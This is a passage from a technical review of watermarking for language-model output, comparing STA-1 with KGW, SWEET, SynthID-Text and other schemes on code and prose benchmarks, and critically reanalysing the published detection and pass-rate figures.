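The Gini index is now inside the square root, which makes a big difference when the index is small. At a Gini index of 0.1 and 200 tokens, the expected score rises from 0.7 to 2.2, and the length needed for an expected score of 2 drops from 1,600 tokens to 160. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that much of STA-1's weakness on code comes from the detector. Fixing the detector would require running a model during detection, preferably with the prompt.

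### What low entropy allows in principle

Cryptographers have also studied how little entropy a watermark needs. In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) aim for a watermark that no efficient observer can notice, even after seeing many outputs under one key, and that survives random replacement of almost half the tokens. Earlier schemes of this kind needed many tokens whose entropy grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The new scheme requires only that a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch have at least one bit of "empirical entropy", meaning the model gave the chosen token a probability of one half or less.

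Their generator closely resembles STA-1. It draws two tokens from the model's probabilities, and a secret hash function assigns each a 0 or a 1. If these bits differ, it keeps the token whose bit matches the next bit of a codeword; otherwise it picks one of the two at random. With γ at one half, this changes the probabilities at a single step exactly as STA-1 does, except that the codeword determines which colour to favour. The codeword looks random to anyone without the key, so they can't learn a pattern in which colour is favoured. Because the code can correct errors, the detector can recover the codeword even though many bits are wrong.

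Mazor and colleagues also deal with repetition explicitly. Because repeated tokens break independence, they prove a weaker claim that holds for at least a quarter of hash functions. Their generator uses a new hash function for each block of text, so in a long enough output the claim will very probably hold for at least one block.

Like most results in cryptography, the theorem rests on an unproved hardness assumption and describes what happens as texts and keys grow, so it gives no guarantee for a 57-token function. Its entropy condition is also hard for code to meet. "Dog" with a probability of 0.80 has an empirical entropy of 0.32 bits and wouldn't count.

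Mazor and colleagues also show that some limits apply to every scheme. Suppose a model writes a long string of zeros and ones, each with probability one half. By changing up to half the symbols, an attacker can reach at least half of all possible strings of that length. Either the detector misses some of those strings, and the attacker can remove the mark, or it flags at least half of all random strings.

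## What the experiments show on code and prose

### The authors' test on code

According to the theory, programs written with STA-1 should be about as likely to work as unwatermarked ones, and its detector should miss many of them. Mao and colleagues tested both predictions on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with test cases, using CodeLLaMA-7B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2023. The model made ten attempts at each problem with each watermark, and the green list always held half the vocabulary.

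In the table, pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass all the tests, and pass@10 is the share of problems that at least one of ten attempts solves. STA-16 is STA-M with up to 16 redraws at high-entropy steps.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | AUC at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.138 | 0.537 | 0.494 |
| STA-1 | 0.147 | 0.494 | 0.677 |
| γ-reweight | 0.142 | 0.488 | 0.671 |
| RDW | 0.134 | 0.470 | 0.628 |
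| KGW, δ = 1 | 0.135 | 0.415 | 0.643 |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 0.098 | 0.372 | 0.775 |
| SWEET | 0.127 | 0.402 | 0.605 |
| STA-16 | 0.140 | 0.476 | 0.764 |

Mao and colleagues report one AUC for a threshold of 2 and another for 2.5. AUC usually means the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, which doesn't depend on any threshold. Their AUC therefore appears to be the average of two rates, the share of marked programs that the detector flags and the share of unmarked programs that it doesn't flag. If so, an AUC of 0.677 means that the detector flags marked programs 35 percentage points more often than unmarked ones.

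The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine missed texts and false alarms differently, so both rates can be calculated. The detector flags about 36% of the STA-1 programs, compared with about 63% for KGW at δ = 2. These percentages are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

KGW at δ = 2 has a stronger signal but produces more broken programs. Pass@1 falls by 29%, and the number of problems solved in ten attempts drops from 88 to 61. STA-1 shows no loss on single attempts. Its slightly higher pass@1 amounts to about 15 extra correct programs out of 1,640, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20.

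KGW at δ = 1 is a fairer comparison for STA-1. In the "dog" example, its formula gives an average green share of 0.60, against 0.59 for STA-1, and it lowers the average probability of "dog" only from 0.80 to 0.77. The two methods also have similar AUC and pass@1 in the experiment. STA-1 does better on pass@10, solving 81 problems against KGW's 68. One possible reason is that KGW used the same key for all ten attempts, which would make the same mistakes recur. Mao and colleagues mention using ten different keys only for the unbiased methods.

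STA-16 has the most striking result. It nearly matches the detection of KGW at δ = 2 and keeps pass@1 at the unwatermarked level. However, Mao and colleagues chose its entropy threshold, 1.95, after trying values from 0 to 2.1 on the same benchmark. The results also don't change smoothly with the number of redraws. STA-M solves 82 problems with 4 redraws, 88 with 8 and 78 with 16.

Some of STA-16's signal may be in material that the function doesn't need. In one example from Mao and colleagues, STA-1 and STA-16 produce the same line of working code, but STA-16 rewords the docstring, the description at the top of a Python function. In another, STA-16 adds a block at the end that runs the docstring's examples as tests. Anyone could delete this material without affecting the function. Two examples don't show how common this is, but they are a reason to measure detection with and without such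 text.

### Ten keys per problem

To test whether the variance theorem matters in practice, Mao and colleagues generated ten programs per problem with ten different keys. The fullest figures are in an earlier preprint, *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2024).

Mao and colleagues measured how much perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, varied across the ten programs for each problem. The average variance was 1.461 for STA-1 and between 1.535 and 2.202 for the other unbiased methods. STA-1 also averaged 3.136 working programs per solved problem, while the others averaged between 2.631 and 2.844. Mao and colleagues conclude that STA-1 carries a lower risk.

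The design can't support that conclusion. If each program gets a fresh key, a watermark that is unbiased for whole texts should give the same results as the unmarked model, apart from chance, however much its probabilities vary between keys. A test of the theorem would generate many programs under each key and compare the averages across keys.

STA-1 also produced the most working programs in total, 254 against 214 to 233 for the other methods. Unbiasedness can't explain this, since it implies equal averages. Reusing the same lists within a program can shift the odds slightly, as shown earlier, but chance is a simpler explanation. The best and worst totals differ by 40, and a gap of about 30 would be typical among five equally good methods.

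The number of working programs per solved problem isn't a good measure of consistency either, because it goes up when a method solves fewer problems. Calculated from the published pass rates, it is 2.6 for the unmarked model and 3.3 for KGW at δ = 1, which would make KGW safer than both STA-1 and no watermark.

The published figures also don't quite agree with each other. The number of solved problems matches pass@10 for every unbiased method, so both tables seem to use the same runs. But STA-1's 254 working programs out of 1,640 would give a pass@1 of 0.155, not the published 0.147, and γ-reweight's 214 would give 0.130, not 0.142. If the published pass@1 values are right, STA-1's lead over γ-reweight shrinks from 40 programs to about 8. The preprint also seems to swap the per-problem averages of γ-reweight and DiPmark at α = 0.3.

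### Changes between versions, and false alarms

In the preprint, STA-1's AUC on code is 0.633, below γ-reweight and both DiPmark settings. In the published paper it is 0.677, the highest of the unbiased methods, although the F1 score at the same threshold hasn't changed. KGW's AUC at δ = 2 fell from 0.795 to 0.775, closer to STA-16's. On prose that GPT-3.5 paraphrased, RDW's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.62, just below STA-1's 0.63. All these changes favour the STA methods. They may correct errors, but Mao and colleagues don't explain them, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

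SWEET's poor result probably has more to do with its settings. A higher entropy threshold leaves fewer marked tokens to count, and Mao and colleagues ran SWEET at 1.95, the threshold they had chosen for STA-M. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) set SWEET's threshold at 0.7 in a later comparison.

The F1 score of 0.114 in the no-watermark row also suggests a false-alarm rate of about 6% on unmarked programs at a threshold of 2, compared with a nominal 2.3%. At a threshold of 2.5, the same back-calculation gives about 4%, compared with a nominal 0.6%. On prose, it gives 2.4% and 0.6% at the two thresholds, almost exactly the nominal rates. The repeated token pairs described earlier probably cause the excess on code.

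Even this estimate is uncertain, because STA-1's own row implies a false-alarm rate below 1%. If the false-alarm rate is 6%, the detector catches 42% of STA-1's programs based on the published AUC, or 33% based on the preprint's. It misses more than half of the programs in every case.

### Results on prose

Prose is much easier to watermark than code. On news-like passages of about 200 tokens from the C4 web collection, Mao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.961 for STA-1 and a perplexity of 7.387, compared with 7.474 for unmarked text. Checking 500 texts took 46 seconds with STA-1 and four hours with RDW.

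Wu and colleagues independently tested STA-1 in 2025 as part of UWBench, a benchmark for unbiased watermarks. The benchmark covers three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, uses texts of about 500 tokens, and includes no coding problems. Some of UWBench's authors also worked on γ-reweight, DiPmark and MCmark, so they were testing STA-1 against their own methods.

MCmark is the method from *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*. It divides the vocabulary into several segments instead of two lists, and the key selects one segment to favour at each step. The table shows the ten-segment version. The last column comes from a separate experiment on repeated prompts, described below.

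| Method | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Drift under repeated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | – | 0.0026 |
| STA-1 | 73.8% | 59.4% | 0.0046 |
| γ-reweight | 75.9% | 66.4% | 0.0071 |
| MCmark | 97.1% | 94.6% | 0.0073 |
| SynthID-Text | 97.3% | 94.7% | 0.0159 |
| KGW, δ = 1 | 79.0% | 68.6% | 0.0093 |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 96.6% | 94.0% | 0.0297 |

STA-1 and γ-reweight perform about equally well, as they did in the authors' own test. SynthID-Text and MCmark, which are also unbiased for single tokens, detect far more watermarked texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which a school or publisher might want, STA-1 misses four texts in ten and SynthID-Text about one in twenty. Being unbiased therefore does not fully explain STA-1's weak detection. STA-1 allows only one redraw per token, whereas SynthID-Text normally runs 30 tournament rounds.

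STA-1 also does worse here than in Mao and colleagues' test, even though the texts are more than twice as long. One likely reason is that their test used the base version of LLaMA-2-7B for prose. Instruction-tuned models tend to be more certain of the next token, which weakens the watermark.

STA-1 does better on repeated prompts. Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts under a fixed key and measured how much each prompt's average quality score differed from the original model's. For summaries, they used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a reference. A second run of the unmarked model differed by 0.0026 through chance, compared with 0.0046 for STA-1 and 0.0159 for SynthID-Text.

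Because the key stays fixed, this experiment comes much closer to testing the variance theorem than the ten-key test does. The results follow the predicted order, with STA-1 lowest, followed by γ-reweight at 0.0071 and the simpler version of RDW at 0.0355. The methods also differ in how they reuse random choices, so variance may not be the whole explanation.

Some of STA-1's advantage comes from its weaker watermark. At δ = 0.5, KGW drifts by only 0.0040, but it detects 44% of texts at 1% false positives. KGW at δ = 1 is closer to STA-1 in detection and drifts about twice as far. The advantage also depends on the task. For translations scored with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference, STA-1 drifts by 0.84 points, while MCmark with 50 segments drifts by 0.77 and detects 95% of texts at 1% false positives.

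With one answer per prompt, STA-1's quality scores are close to those of the unmarked model. Its BERTScore on summaries is 0.3066, compared with 0.3077 without a watermark and 0.2769 for KGW at δ = 2.

Once a paraphrasing model has rewritten the text, detection of STA-1 falls to near chance in both studies.

### Newer tests on code

Researchers have since tested several of STA-1's rivals on newer code models. *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and *Code Acrostic* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. Both report results on HumanEval.

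| Study | Method | Pass@1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javidnia and colleagues | No watermark | 55.2% | – |
| | EXP-edit | 55.0% | 0.486 |
| | KGW | 30.8% | 0.771 |
| | SWEET | 42.0% | 0.798 |
| | SWaRL | 58.2% | 0.725 |
| Lin and colleagues | No watermark | 53.1% | – |
| | KGW | 54.3% | 0.685 |
| | SWEET | 54.9% | 0.692 |
| | EWD | 54.9% | 0.750 |
| | Code Acrostic | 51.2% | 0.772 |

AUROC here is the usual AUC, which covers all thresholds. It would probably be higher than 0.677 for STA-1, so the figures from the two kinds of test aren't comparable. (Javidnia and colleagues call one method WLLM, which appears to be KGW.)

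EXP-edit, the other version of RDW, is the method in the table most similar to STA-1, and it is also unbiased. It barely changes pass@1, but its AUROC is no better than chance. On MBPP, a second set of Python problems, its AUROC is 0.598, compared with 0.890 for KGW. KGW and SWEET are much easier to detect but break many programs. SWaRL trains the model, with rewards for passing tests and for being recognised by a detector. The reward for passing tests may explain why it beats the unmarked model.

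Lin and colleagues find no such damage from KGW or SWEET. The two watermarks' gains over the unmarked model are only two or three problems out of 164, which is well within chance. Javidnia and colleagues used a strong setting, with δ = 3 and a green list of one quarter of the vocabulary, so the damage from KGW depends on how strongly it favors green-list tokens.

The strength of STA-1's signal also depends on the sampling temperature. Javidnia and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, which sharpens the model's probabilities before each draw. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, this temperature changes them to about 0.999 and 0.001. STA-1's second draw would then almost always give the same token as its first, so redrawing would add practically no signal. KGW can still favour a green token by adding to its score. Low temperatures are common for code, so STA-1's results with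 ordinary sampling may overstate how well it works on code in practice.

Lin and colleagues also compared detection with and without the explanations and comments around the code, using one fixed threshold for all methods. Removing that text lowered the detection rate from 87% to 16% for SWEET, from 87% to 21% for EWD, and from 24% to 17% for KGW. STA-1 would probably have the same weakness, since its signal also comes from places where the model has a choice of words. Mao and colleagues asked their model for code without explanations, but it still copied or reworded docstrings.

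Yu and colleagues compared methods over a range of watermark strengths. They averaged each method's F1 score over a shared range of pass@1 to compare detection at the same code quality. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on HumanEval, that range was 7.9% to 39.0%. Under ordinary sampling, the averages were 0.745 for KGW, 0.784 for SWEET and 0.702 for SynthID-Text. Their own method, which uses the programming language's grammar to decide where to add the watermark, scored 0.811.

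Under beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence instead of drawing tokens at random, KGW rose to 0.832 and SWEET fell to 0.742. Their ranking therefore depends on how the model generates code.

SynthID-Text's low score is weak evidence about unbiased watermarks, because Yu and colleagues ran it in a mode that distorts the model's probabilities. The weakest scores in their tables are also puzzlingly high. With false positives fixed at 1%, as they report, an undetectable watermark would score close to zero. Yet the weakest results cluster just above two thirds, which is the F1 score of a detector that flags everything. A score of 0.70 may therefore mean that the detector barely distinguishes watermarked text from other text.

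None of the studies cited here tests STA-1 on code with a current model. Yu and colleagues cite the method but leave it out of their comparison. The only direct evidence comes from CodeLLaMA-7B-Instruct, which solves 14% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. The much smaller models in the two newer HumanEval tests solve more than half. If better models are also more certain of each token, STA-1's watermark will be weaker in their code.
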